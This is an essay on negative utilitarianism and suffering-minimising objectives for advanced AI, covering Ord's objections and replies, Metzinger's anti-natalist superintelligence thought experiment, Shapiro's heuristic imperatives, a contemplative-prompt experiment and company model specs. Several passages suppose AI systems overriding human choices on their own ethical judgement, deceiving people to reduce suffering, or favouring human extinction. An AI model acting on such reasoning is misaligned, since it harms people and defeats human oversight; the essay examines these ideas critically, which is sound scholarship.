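# Negative Utilitarianism and Minimizing Suffering as an Objective for Advanced AI

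## Negative utilitarianism and Toby Ord's objections to it

Negative utilitarianism is a theory in moral philosophy on which an act is right if and only if no available act would lead to less suffering. It is a close relative of classical utilitarianism, on which an act is right if and only if no available act would lead to a greater sum of happiness minus suffering. Both theories judge acts by their results alone. They part over what happiness is worth. Write H for the total happiness that follows from an act and S for the total suffering. The two rules are then:

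- Classical utilitarianism: choose the act with the largest H − S.
- Negative utilitarianism: choose the act with the smallest S.

Milder versions of negative utilitarianism count happiness but give it less weight than suffering. On these views, the best outcome is the one with the largest wH − S, where H is happiness, S is suffering, and w is between 0 and 1.

The difference between classical and negative utilitarianism may not show in how people behave, because hardly anyone lives by a formula, and a person who thinks suffering matters most will usually balk at a conclusion that looks monstrous. A machine that scores outcomes and picks the highest would act on that conclusion unless its builders added a safeguard. Suppose one option yields 1,000 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and another yields no happiness and 9 of suffering. The first scores higher on the classical formula, by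 990 to −9. On the negative formula the second is better because it contains less suffering, and this would still be true if the first offered a million units of happiness. Anyone who proposes reducing suffering as an AI system's objective (what its makers build, train or instruct it to bring about) therefore needs to know the philosophical objections to it as a criterion of right action, and how good the answers are.

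Much of that argument depends on one essay, *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. He addressed it to friends in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, after learning that some of them were negative utilitarians. He objects only to the view's unequal treatment of suffering and happiness, not to utilitarianism itself.

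### Popper's remarks and Smart's name

The modern debate starts with Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper argued that pain and pleasure are not morally symmetrical, because suffering makes a direct appeal for help and there is no similar call to make a contented man happier. He proposed replacing the goal of the greatest happiness with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all".

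R. N. Smart named the theory in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a short note in the journal *Mind*. Smart took Popper's maxim as a full criterion of right action and concluded that a ruler with a painless weapon would have a duty to wipe out humanity. That objection now has its own literature. According to Ord, Popper replied that the conclusion would probably follow from such a criterion, but that he had offered only a rule of thumb for public policy, alongside two others, to tolerate the tolerant and to resist tyranny. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* is consistent with that reading. Popper wanted reformers to change one institution at a time, and he used human misery to decide which problem they should take up first.

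Magnus Vinding disagrees in his long reply to Ord, *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2022). He points out that the passage on pain and pleasure is in a footnote to a different chapter from the three principles, and that Popper elsewhere traced all moral urgency to the urgency of suffering. Vinding and Ord agree on the main point, that Popper was not a utilitarian of any kind, but Popper did believe in the asymmetry that Ord attacks.

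Ord also claims that, as far as he knows, no mainstream philosopher has ever supported negative utilitarianism. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2016) responds with counterexamples. Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist describe themselves as "members of the negative utilitarian family", and J. W. N. Watkins called himself a "sort of negative utilitarian". Clark Wolf defends a negative principle for choices about population, and Thomas Metzinger proposes that we minimise conscious suffering wherever possible. Knutsson adds Ingemar Hedenius and Joseph Mendola, whose views come close. These examples are enough to refute Ord's claim, since his own definition includes mild versions of the theory. They are weaker evidence of support for the strict version, because Arrhenius and Bykvist give suffering extra weight without ignoring happiness, and Knutsson himself notes that Hedenius valued things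 other than well-being and so would not qualify as a utilitarian.

### Four forms, and the two that ignore happiness or nearly so

Ord sorts negative utilitarians into four groups by how far they think happiness can make up for suffering. He raises a separate objection to each group's view and a fifth objection to all four.

| Form | How happiness counts | Ord's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | It does not; only suffering counts | Indifference to lost happiness |
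| Lexical | It breaks ties, but no amount of it makes up for any suffering, however slight | The pinprick |
| Lexical threshold | It makes up for some suffering, but there is an amount of suffering that no happiness can make up for | Continuity |
| Weak | It can make up for any suffering, but counts for less | No common scale |

"Lexical" refers to the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

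Ord objects to absolute negative utilitarianism by imagining a utopia of love and joy, with no suffering, that is about to lose nearly all its happiness. Its people would live on with only mild pleasures, listening to muzak and eating potatoes. One person can prevent the loss, but because nobody suffers either way, the absolute form gives that person no reason to do so. Ord finds this "devastatingly callous".

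Vinding replies that words such as "threat" and "lose" suggest suffering that the example rules out, and that people tend to favour whatever already exists, a bias Ord wrote about with Nick Bostrom in 2006. Vinding proposes starting instead with an empty universe and choosing between creating a blissful world and creating a world of perfectly untroubled beings who miss nothing. It is then far from obvious that choosing the second world is a mistake. This reframing removes some of the example's force. But absolute negative utilitarianism still ranks the two worlds as exactly equal, and anyone who thinks joy is worth having for its own sake will reject that ranking from any starting point. To defend it, Vinding needs the older Epicurean and Buddhist idea that untroubled contentment lacks nothing, and this is his fundamental disagreement with Ord.

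The lexical form avoids exact indifference because happiness breaks the tie. Ord then imagines that one inhabitant of the utopia pricks a thumb on a rose thorn and finds the pain already outweighed by the rose's scent. The lexical form would oblige us to reduce everyone to muzak and potatoes if that would prevent the prick. Thomas Hurka makes the same objection using the example of a toothache in a world of billions of ecstatic people.

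Vinding answers that the pain has a real victim, the moment of experience itself, and that pleasure at another moment does not obviously compensate it. He also notes that a version of the theory based on preferences could forbid the sacrifice, since the inhabitants would hate to lose what they have. The first answer is hard to accept because the person with the sore thumb thinks the bargain is a good one, so the complaint has to be made on behalf of a slice of that person's life rather than the person. Still, both of Ord's stories count only against the extreme forms of negative utilitarianism. A pinprick falls below any sensible threshold, and on the weak form a garden full of joy easily outweighs it.

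### The threshold and the chain from agony to a pinprick

Many people who feel the pull of negative utilitarianism are thinking of torture or of Auschwitz, and they hold that no quantity of pleasure elsewhere could make up for such things. That is the lexical threshold form. Ord's argument against it runs down a ladder and up another:

1. Take a million people in extreme agony. Between agony and a pinprick lies a long series of intensities, each barely distinguishable from the next. If no step is infinitely worse than the step below it, a million agonies are only finitely many times as bad as a million pinpricks.
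2. Now remove the pinpricks one at a time. If one more pinprick never makes things infinitely worse, a million pinpricks are only finitely many times as bad as one. So a million agonies are only finitely many times as bad as one pinprick.
3. Holders of the threshold view accept that some happiness outweighs a pinprick. Let it be one happy year of life. Preventing the million agonies is then only finitely many times as good as a happy year.
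4. Climb up from the happy year by tiny additions of value. If more happiness can always buy the next addition, some amount of happiness is worth more than preventing the million agonies, which the threshold view denies.

If, for illustration, 1,000 steps separate a pinprick from agony and each is 1 per cent worse than the one below, agony is about 21,000 times as bad as a pinprick. A million agonies are then as bad as 21 billion pinpricks, and 21 billion happy years outweigh them. A world of seven billion happy people would reach that total in three years.

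Ord says that anyone who resists this argument must accept a strange jump between two nearly identical intensities of pain, at some particular pinprick, or at a point where more happiness can no longer add even a tiny amount of value. He concedes that a determined defender could accept one of these jumps.

Knutsson thinks the defender need not choose from these options. Saying that some suffering is "infinitely" worse than a pinprick goes further than saying it is worse than any number of pinpricks. The line between such suffering and lesser suffering can also be vague, just as some people are bald and others are not, though no single hair makes the difference. Vinding (2020), in *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, likewise rejects the idea that the priority begins when a scorching object reaches some exact temperature. In his reply to Ord, Vinding also objects that describing suffering as "finitely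 many times as bad" assumes that values are ordinary numbers that add up, which a lexical view denies.

Knutsson's last suggestion is to cap the total value of happiness. If all possible happiness is worth at most 1 million units, it can outweigh 500,000 units of suffering but never 2 million. This view is consistent, but it looks much like the third of Ord's jumps, as Knutsson partly concedes, because more happy lives add almost nothing near the cap. The appeal to vagueness is philosophically stronger, but it would be less helpful to someone writing a scoring rule for a machine, who must either draw the line somewhere or leave the borderline cases unranked.

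In *The weight of suffering* (2022), Andreas Mogensen gives a different argument, which supports the threshold. He starts from two claims about populations that many people find plausible. One is that some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living. The other is that adding any number of excellent lives makes the world worse if enough lives not worth living are added with them, even if each of those lives is only slightly bad. He also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking.

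The proof first shows that one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. Suppose instead that it were no worse than some number of them, say a thousand. Repeating the comparison ten billion times would then make ten billion tortured lives no worse than ten trillion slightly bad ones, which contradicts the first claim. Next, add any number of blissful lives to the world. By the second claim, adding enough slightly bad lives as well would make the overall change a loss. A single tortured life is worse than all those slightly bad lives together, so adding it in their place would also make the change a loss. Some lifetime suffering is therefore so deep that no amount of well-being in other lives can counterbalance it.

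Mogensen explores this conclusion without endorsing it. He thinks its most serious problem is that it seems to make extinction desirable, since a long future will almost certainly contain at least one such life. Vinding replies in *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, that the conclusion ranks terrible lives against good ones and does not address killing or violating rights, which may be bad in themselves. Mogensen also stresses that the conclusion is about value, not about what anyone ought to do.

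None of this refutes Ord, whose ladder argument would defeat Mogensen's first claim, that small evils never add up to a great one. But anyone who accepts Ord's argument must also accept that enough lives just short of worth living are worse than ten billion lives of unrelieved agony. Many specialists in population ethics find that conclusion repugnant, though some do not.

### The weak form and the missing scale

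One could retreat to the weak form, which holds that enough happiness can outweigh any suffering but that suffering counts for more. Ord asks what "more" could mean, given that neither happiness nor suffering comes in natural units. If we measure both by their moral importance, a unit of one matters as much as a unit of the other, and the view becomes classical utilitarianism. The only alternative he sees is to measure both by how much they raise or lower a person's well-being.

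Weak negative utilitarianism is hard to distinguish from classical utilitarianism. A weak negative utilitarian who gives happiness a tenth of the weight of suffering ranks outcomes by 0.1H − S, where H is total happiness and S is total suffering. A classical utilitarian who measures happiness in units ten times as large ranks them the same way. Unless something independent fixes the size of the unit, the two theories are equivalent.

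Vinding offers felt intensity as the independent measure. On this measure, suffering might be worse than equally intense happiness is good. Knutsson mentions the just noticeable difference, the smallest change that a person can detect. He has some doubt that the two feelings share a scale, but observes that classical utilitarians need one just as much, since they subtract suffering from happiness. That seems right, and it makes this the least damaging of Ord's objections to the weak form taken on its own. But an objective of this kind would contain an exchange rate between suffering and happiness that somebody had to choose.

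### Worse for everyone

Ord's last argument, which he regards as the main one, applies to all four forms of negative utilitarianism. People often accept discomfort for the sake of enjoyment. They sprint for a bus to reach the theatre, or sit hungry through the end of a film. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness, with both measured by their contribution to well-being. Each person gains 10 − 5 = 5. If happiness counts only a tenth as much as suffering, however, the trade scores 1 − 5 = −4, while refusing it scores 0. On this weighting, the trade is wrong and preventing it is obligatory, even though it benefits everyone involved.

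If happiness has more than half the weight of suffering, the theory allows this trade, but at any weight below five sixths it still forbids trading 5 units of suffering for 6 of happiness. For every weight below 1, the theory forbids some bargain that would leave everyone better off. The absolute and lexical forms forbid all such bargains, and the threshold form forbids those in which the suffering exceeds the threshold.

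Knutsson questions Ord's everyday cases. Exercise prevents illness, and walking out of a film can be frustrating, so a person who cared only about avoiding suffering might still exercise and stay to the end of the film. His clearer example is someone who lets a drug company make them ill for a short time and spends the fee on champagne instead of a decent sparkling wine. If negative utilitarianism implies that the person shouldn't do this, he says, that is reasonable. His reply answers the bus and film examples but not Ord's arithmetic, which doesn't depend on them.

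Knutsson shows that two positions avoid the result of this arithmetic. One can deny that anything is good or bad *for* an individual, rather than morally. Or one can hold that suffering outweighs happiness within a person's own life by the same margin as it does morally. On that second view, the trade leaves each person at −4, and nobody benefits. But everyone in Ord's story wants the trade, so this view implies that they all misjudge their own good.

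Vinding reverses the example by imagining people who would refuse 5 units of intense suffering in return for 10 units of intense pleasure, a trade that classical utilitarianism would oblige them to accept. Both theories set a fixed rate for trading suffering against pleasure, so both override people whose own rate differs, unless well-being consists in getting what one prefers. Vinding's reply to Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, records him granting that objections with a classical counterpart have little force in choosing between the two theories. Gustafsson has since looked for cases without such a counterpart. Both Knutsson and Vinding add that in practice a negative utilitarian would let people run their own lives, since policing every trade would cause more misery than it prevented. That is a sensible prediction about human enforcers, but it depends on the side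 effects of interference and would not hold wherever someone could interfere without causing any.

Ord's final objections are more practical. Many negative utilitarians believe that the average life contains more bad than good. Ord argues that this would make murder an improvement, other things being equal, and that the best health service would save as few people as possible, so North Korea would be a better model than France. The healthcare objection is weak. Knutsson doubts that making Swedish healthcare more like North Korea's would reduce suffering, and Vinding would rather copy Belgium or the Netherlands, which offer good pain relief and legal euthanasia. Negative utilitarians have a weaker reply to the objection about murder. Those who count thwarted wishes or broken life plans as bad can condemn a painless killing for the victim's sake, but those who count only felt suffering have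 to appeal to the fear and grief that killing causes and to the good the victim would have done for others.

### Suffering-focused ethics

Ord suspects that many people drawn to negative utilitarianism want something else, perhaps to help the worst off first. He also does not object to classical utilitarians whose reason for focusing on suffering is that relieving it is often the most effective way to do good.

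More views lie between the two theories than Ord's four forms suggest. *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* (Knutsson and Vinding, 2024) uses the term in its title for a family of views that give foremost priority to reducing suffering. Strict negative utilitarianism is one of these views; it is impartial and aims only to minimise suffering or ill-being. Others combine a duty to reduce suffering with rights that protect life and autonomy. Ragnar Ohlsson's 1979 version absolutely prohibits benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable if someone else would die or suffer unbearably as a result. Some views give suffering priority only in politics and leave private life freer, which is roughly Popper's position.

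Ord's arguments apply only in part to this family of views. A view that forbids killing outright does not permit what Smart's ruler does, whatever value it gives to happiness, and a view concerned with severe suffering can ignore pinpricks. Knutsson and Vinding explain that several of these views also lead to a concern with s-risks, the risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale. Holding these views requires believing that extreme suffering comes first. Only the strictest also require believing that nothing else counts, which is the belief that the formula "choose the smallest S" would write into a machine.

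## A thought experiment and two proposals for AI that reduces suffering

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017), the philosopher of mind Thomas Metzinger imagines a superintelligence that far exceeds people at every kind of thinking and starts out with ordinary human values. Without being programmed to, it concludes that reducing suffering comes first. From this it derives anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong, or bad, to bring new beings into existence.

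### Metzinger's argument

Metzinger sets aside the usual fears about advanced AI. His machine is benevolent, respects our interests and keeps the values its makers gave it. People accept that it reasons better than they do about ethics as well as about facts. Its reasoning runs as follows:

1. Conscious life on Earth contains far more suffering and frustrated desire than the creatures living it can notice, because evolution built self-deception into their nervous systems. Almost none of them achieves even a neutral balance.
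2. Suffering is more than happiness with a minus sign. It brings an urgent need for change and a sense of losing control of oneself. Most people already share Popper's sense that suffering has the more urgent claim on us.
3. People value happiness highly, but their own judgements therefore imply a still higher value, which is to minimise suffering.
4. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
5. So non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on this planet. Human beings cannot see this because of what Metzinger calls existence bias.

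The scenario ends when the machine "decides to act benevolently". Metzinger doesn't say what it does next, though he later imagines it presenting its findings and trying to persuade us to end life on Earth peacefully.

The first two steps overlap more than the essay suggests. Classical utilitarianism scores a life with 60 units of happiness and 70 of suffering at −10, so no asymmetry is needed to conclude that the life would be better not begun. A life with 70 units of happiness and 60 of suffering scores +10, so the same conclusion does require an asymmetry. If happiness counts for half as much as suffering, the score becomes 35 − 60 = −25. Metzinger's machine believes that nearly all lives are of the first kind. If it were right, someone who accepted every one of Ord's objections to negative utilitarianism could still agree with the machine.

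The fourth step is true but adds little to the argument. A person who never exists neither suffers nor benefits from that, so it is odd to speak of that person's best interest. The machine has to show that a world without these lives is better than a world with them, and for that it must rely on the earlier steps.

Metzinger describes existence bias as our deepest cognitive bias, a readiness to do almost anything to prolong our own existence, even when this is irrational. He connects it with the craving for existence that the Buddha described, and with the neuroscientist Karl Friston's proposal that we predict our own survival and then act to make the prediction come true. If the bias is real, the fact that nearly everyone would reject the machine's conclusion is not much evidence that the conclusion is wrong.

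Using the bias this way raises two difficulties. First, the bias concerns staying alive, while anti-natalism concerns starting new lives. A woman who clings to life irrationally may still judge correctly that her children are glad to have been born. Second, evolution also explains why pain feels urgent, since animals that ignored their injuries left fewer descendants. If an evolutionary origin discredits our attachment to life, it should also cast some doubt on the intuition in the second step. Metzinger can answer that the urgency is part of what suffering is like, whatever its origin, but people who love being alive can say much the same about their love of life.

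Metzinger calls the scenario a cognitive tool and neither predicts it nor assigns it a probability. He says it shows only that a purely ethical anti-natalism in a superior machine is conceivable. He also separates anti-natalism from killing. Anti-natalists generally respect the rights of those already alive and ask people to stop having children, whereas Smart's ruler would use a painless weapon to kill everyone.

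Metzinger also concedes that the empirical premise may be false, or that we might make it false with meditation, new drugs or neurotechnology. The machine might help by changing how our brains work, so that our lives have a positive balance or move beyond the opposition of pleasure and pain. He calls this "Scenario 2". He doubts it would be enough, because wild animals would still suffer even if all 7.3 billion people then alive became "vegan Buddhas".

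Scenario 2 is a bigger problem for the argument than Metzinger allows. Suppose the machine could remove all suffering from future lives. An absolute negative utilitarian would then be indifferent between those lives and none, and anyone who gives happiness any weight would prefer that the lives exist. The case for non-existence holds only if some suffering remains and it either outweighs the happiness or cannot be outweighed by any amount of happiness. Metzinger leaves open whether his machine would give suffering such absolute priority.

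### Gloor's reply

Lukas Gloor published *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment* on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that researches how to reduce suffering. He is sympathetic to much of Metzinger's essay. He thinks there are many reasons to put suffering first and that existence bias is a concept "with substantial merit". But he objects that Metzinger leaves the AI underspecified. Gloor suspects there is no uniquely correct way to teach an AI "ethics", so its conclusions will depend on what its builders meant by the word.

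Suppose the builders have the machine learn from people's choices. A couple who know how hard life can be decide to have a child, and the machine infers that they consider life worth starting. Gloor points out that a machine built to infer revealed preferences would never find that humans are biased, because it treats whatever they choose as what they value. The builders could instead aim at extrapolated preferences, meaning what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent. But people are inconsistent in many ways, and there are many ways to make them consistent. Depending on the procedure, the machine might correct the couple's attachment to life or their horror of pain.

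Metzinger claimed only that the scenario was conceivable, and Gloor agrees that it is, given a suitable recipe. But the reply does defeat the stronger claim that a mind better than ours at ethics would discover anti-natalism. Metzinger cannot easily resist this, because he denies that there are moral facts to discover. On his account, the machine only looks for the best way to make our intuitions consistent. If "suffering comes first" conflicts with "human life should go on", dropping either one restores consistency, and greater intelligence does not settle which should go. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a similar point about the company's own systems, arguing that intelligence alone cannot determine ethical trade-offs.

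The factual premise still matters, because if most lives do contain much more suffering than the people living them realise, any procedure based on what better-informed people would want has to take that into account. Such people might still want humanity to continue. Gloor objects that a view concerned only with experience leaves out people's life goals and what gives their lives meaning, and these could matter to them even after they learned how much suffering their lives contain.

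Gloor says the builders could either allow the machine to conclude that our preference for existence is a bias, or rule that out in advance by making the preference an axiom. He suggests that people might accept an unwelcome conclusion if the machine could persuade them by argument alone, without trickery. That condition seems fair, but the better the machine is at arguing, the harder it will be to check that it hasn't used trickery.

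### Shapiro's three imperatives

The problem with Metzinger's machine was that it ranked one value above the rest. David Shapiro, who makes videos about AI, proposes giving a machine three aims at once. *Use these three heuristic imperatives to solve alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his instruction to a chatbot to reduce suffering, increase prosperity and increase understanding throughout the universe.

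The case for having several aims rests on a comparison with human motivation. *Heuristic Imperatives*, from the GATO Framework, a project that promotes the idea, asks AI systems to follow all three aims together and balance them "as humans do with their various needs and motivations". A person who needs food, rest and company does not usually pursue one of them without limit. The hope is that a machine with three aims would be similarly moderate, since an extreme gain on one would tend to set back the others.

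The name "heuristic imperatives" reflects this preference for plain language. The imperatives were previously called "core objective functions", and in machine learning an objective function is a formula whose value the training process raises or lowers. *What is a heuristic imperative?*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, drops the older term as "inaccurate and vague". A heuristic is a rule of thumb, so the new name suggests more room for judgement.

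One participant in that discussion asks what "suffering" and "prosperity" mean, and observes that any politician could endorse both aims and do nothing. The reply is that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, understands these matters with more nuance than the people arguing about them. This is reasonable for ordinary cases, because a language model can distinguish a toothache from a good meal, but it doesn't help when people who understand the words disagree about what should count.

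Metzinger's list for his machine includes pain, unpleasant feelings and consciously experienced preference frustration. Pain and preference frustration can occur separately. For example, a marathon runner is in pain but is getting what she wants, while a man who learns that his novel will never be published is frustrated in what he wants but may feel no pain. In the same essay, Metzinger offers a unit, the "negative self-model moment", which is any moment when a conscious system has an unpleasant experience and identifies with it. To count these moments, a machine would have to determine which systems are conscious, including which animals and computer programs, and when they identify with what they feel. It would also have to determine how many moments of boredom equal one of agony.

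A commenter on the LessWrong post raises a second objection, describing a future in which the AI is prosperous and knows everything: "No people, hence zero suffering." Whether the other two aims rule this out depends on how one reads them, as some invented scores show.

| World | Prosperity | Understanding | Suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| People remain and are better off | 200 | 200 | 50 |
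| Machines only, and machines can prosper | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Machines only, and only living things can prosper | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

If machines can prosper, the world without people beats the world with them on every aim, so no choice of weights will change the result. The GATO Framework comes close to allowing this reading, since it says AI should benefit "all life forms, including humans and machines". Counting only the prosperity of living things doesn't solve the problem either. With equal weights, the world without people still scores 0 + 1,000 − 0 = 1,000, against 200 + 200 − 50 = 350 for the world of better-off people. It loses only if the builders add a rule that no aim may fall below its present level. Asking for all three aims at once suggests such a rule, but asking for balance suggests that gains on one aim can make up for losses on another.

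A chatbot with Shapiro's three sentences in its instructions would not do this arithmetic, and would probably identify a world of prosperous machines as a perverse reading of them. Another LessWrong commenter accepts the imperatives as a reasonable starting point for the AI of the time but considers them "thoroughly insufficient". Even a perfect English description of human values might not make a model behave acceptably in every unusual case, because it can respond to strange inputs in ways its makers never saw in testing.

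### The "boundless care" experiment

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, tested an instruction that puts suffering first. They want to build four ideas from Buddhism into AI: mindfulness (monitoring one's own reasoning), emptiness (holding beliefs and goals as provisional), non-duality (drawing no sharp line between oneself and others) and boundless care (unconditional care for the flourishing of all beings). Their prompt for boundless care is narrower than their definition. In it, they instruct the model to make alleviating suffering "the foundational criterion for interpreting rules" and never mention flourishing.

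The researchers took 100 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of potentially harmful requests, and gave each to OpenAI's GPT-4o in seven ways, once on its own and six times with different contemplative instructions. GPT-4o then graded its own answers on seven criteria, which the researchers combined into a score out of 100. In the first version of the paper, from April 2025, answers to the bare requests averaged 59.42, and answers with the boundless care prompt averaged 71.63. A prompt combining all four ideas did best, at 74.71. When a student asked for help cheating on the next day's test, GPT-4o refused in one line without added instructions. With the boundless care prompt, it also refused, but it acknowledged the student's stress and suggested talking to the teacher and studying the most important topics.

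The gain is hard to attribute to the priority on suffering, because the non-duality prompt, which is about interdependence, averaged almost the same score (71.26). The study had no control prompt that only asked the model to think carefully before answering. The grading also favoured the contemplative style, because wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance made up 40 per cent of the score. A rise of about 31 points on each of those three would produce the entire gain, even if the answers became no less harmful.

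We also can't learn much from single answers to harmful requests about how an agent would pursue the aim over time. When someone asks for a way to manipulate a girlfriend, the kind answer and the safe answer are much the same. The harder cases are those where kindness and safety conflict, such as when an agent could prevent a lot of suffering by deceiving people or overriding what they want. The prompt includes instructions to stay flexible about rules and to let compassion grow with capabilities. That is harmless enough in a chat window, but an agent with real power might take it as permission to break a rule that protects people. Laukkonen and colleagues intend emptiness to stop a system from fixating on any one goal, but their experiment doesn't test this safeguard in an agent.

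They sketch a mathematical version for future systems using active inference, a theory in which an agent acts to make its observations match its predictions. The agent would estimate others' well-being along with its own state, and would give extra weight to signs of their distress. But it would minimise free energy, which is roughly how badly its model fits what it observes. An agent that expected misery would find a miserable world unsurprising, so the builders would have to make it expect others to be well. They would also have to prevent it from reducing the signs of distress without reducing the distress itself, which it could do by teaching people to hide their pain.

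### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Leading AI companies now publish documents about how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is the final authority on the company's vision for its Claude models and plays a crucial part in their training. It describes Claude in terms normally used for humans, such as virtue and wisdom. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), also finds that the constitution emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI prefers principles and rules of action. A good character includes compassion, but aiming for good character is very different from aiming to minimise total suffering.

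OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), harm minimisation means respecting firm safety boundaries and taking account of the foreseeable consequences of the model's own actions. Despite its name, this is narrower than negative utilitarianism, because a model could satisfy it without doing anything about existing suffering. It is also only one of the five values, which Mowshowitz notes often conflict. He regrets that OpenAI cut back earlier passages on kindness and loving humanity, which it treated as matters of style.

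In March 2026, OpenAI had already written that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. The October Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warns against a model that decides for itself what a person truly wants, or "what future society should choose". Under that guidance, a machine that reached Metzinger's conclusion could show people its evidence and ask them to reconsider having children, but it could not treat its prediction of their decision as a decision they had already made.

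## The world destruction argument and Simon Knutsson's reply

Metzinger kept anti-natalism apart from killing. The most common objection to negative utilitarianism is that the theory itself makes no such separation. Philosophers call this the world destruction argument, or the elimination argument:

1. Negative utilitarianism makes it right to do whatever leaves the least suffering.
2. Someone could be in a position to kill everyone painlessly when every other available act would leave some suffering.
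3. So negative utilitarianism implies that it would be right for that person to kill everyone.
4. It would be wrong.
5. So negative utilitarianism is false.

A defender has to either say that the situation in premise 2 will never arise, accept the killing and reject premise 4, or change the theory.

The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius made the argument in 1955 against his own theory that no good can make up for certain evils, and R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* made it in English three years later. Smart supported the second premise by pointing out that everyone now alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so an instant and painless weapon would inevitably reduce suffering. He also thought that adding a separate rule against tyranny would not block the argument. The usual reason to resist even a benevolent tyrant is the misery that tyranny brings in the long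 run, and no one would be left to suffer it after the weapon was used. Ord drops the requirement that the killing be painless. He says a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world "even by violent means", because the suffering involved would be small compared with that of everyday life.

The world destruction argument applies most strongly to the absolute and lexical forms, which imply that an otherwise perfect future containing a single pinprick is worse than no future at all. The threshold form implies the same about any future that contains suffering beyond the threshold, as ours almost certainly does. The weak form implies it only about futures in which the suffering, given its extra weight, exceeds the happiness.

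### Five arguments against two theories

In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) accepts that killing everyone can be right under negative utilitarianism. He asks whether this is a reason to prefer classical utilitarianism, which many of the argument's supporters favor. He collects five elimination arguments from the literature, three of them against classical utilitarianism.

| Argument | Situation in which killing everyone would be right | Theory it targets |
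|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Someone can kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth, painlessly | Negative |
| Paradise with Suffering | The world is a paradise, but some suffering remains, perhaps mild and brief | Negative |
| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination | Future suffering will exceed future happiness if life continues | Classical |
| Suboptimal Earth | Someone can replace everyone with beings who have more total well-being | Classical |
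| Suboptimal Paradise | Nobody suffers at all, but replacements would have slightly more total well-being | Classical |

The last two are versions of the replacement argument. Dale Jamieson described it in 1984 as one reason many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism. Knutsson finds that academic authors have barely mentioned it since, though they still cite the world destruction argument against negative utilitarianism. J. J. C. Smart, R. N. Smart's brother, wrote in 1989 that a classical utilitarian could be a "benevolent world exploder" only by being a pessimist like Schopenhauer. Suboptimal Paradise is a counterexample, because its inhabitants are perfectly happy and classical utilitarianism still implies that someone should kill them to make room for others who are happier.

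An example with invented numbers shows how the verdict changes with the weight given to suffering. Each option's score is its happiness minus k times its suffering. Classical utilitarianism sets k at 1, and a weak form of negative utilitarianism that gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness sets k at 10.

| Option | Happiness | Suffering | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 50 | Absolute form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
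| Carry on | 150 | 100 | 50 | −850 | −4,850 | −100 |
| Relieve suffering | 200 | 5 | 195 | 150 | −50 | −5 |
| Painless extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill and replace | 600 | 200 | 400 | −1,400 | −9,400 | −200 |

Replacement scores 600 − 200k and relief scores 200 − 5k, so replacement wins when k is below about 2.05. Relief then wins until k reaches 40, where its score falls to zero. Extinction wins when k is above 40, and also on the absolute form. Ord's violent version also holds on the absolute form, provided the violence causes less than the 5 units of suffering that relief would leave.

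In this example, a moderate priority for suffering protects people from both kinds of killing, but this depends on the numbers. If the replacements had 600 units of happiness and never suffered, they would score 600 and replacement would beat relief for any value of k. On the absolute form, replacement would tie with extinction.

### Killing to prevent harm and killing to create happiness

A classical utilitarian might answer that their theory recommends killing everyone in fewer situations than negative utilitarianism does. Knutsson replies that nobody has explained how to count the situations, and that each theory recommends some killings the other condemns. For example, classical utilitarianism recommends the killing in "Kill and replace", which negative utilitarianism condemns because it doubles the suffering.

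Knutsson's strongest argument is that killing to prevent something bad is among the least objectionable kinds of killing. Most of us accept that a vet may put down an injured animal, and that a police officer may shoot someone who is about to commit murder. Creating more total happiness does not seem a good enough reason to kill.

The contrast has some force, but these cases are unusually favourable to it. The animal benefits from its death, and the gunman is the source of the danger, whereas a world destroyer would kill people who threaten nobody and want to live. A closer comparison is the surgeon who kills one patient and gives her organs to five others, a standard counterexample to utilitarianism that Knutsson mentions. The surgeon also kills to prevent harm, yet few people excuse the killing. Killing everyone to prevent suffering may still be less objectionable than killing everyone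 to create bliss, but most people would call both monstrous.

Knutsson also argues that the loss would be smaller than people think, because most sentient beings on Earth fare very badly. He cites two experts, F. Bailey Norwood and Sara Shields, who rated the welfare of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged hens −8 and −7, and beef cattle 6 and 2. Norwood gave chickens raised for meat 3, while Shields gave them −8, which suggests how much such estimates depend on who makes them. If Knutsson is right that suffering outweighs happiness overall, and this continues, classical utilitarianism also favours painless extinction over carrying on.

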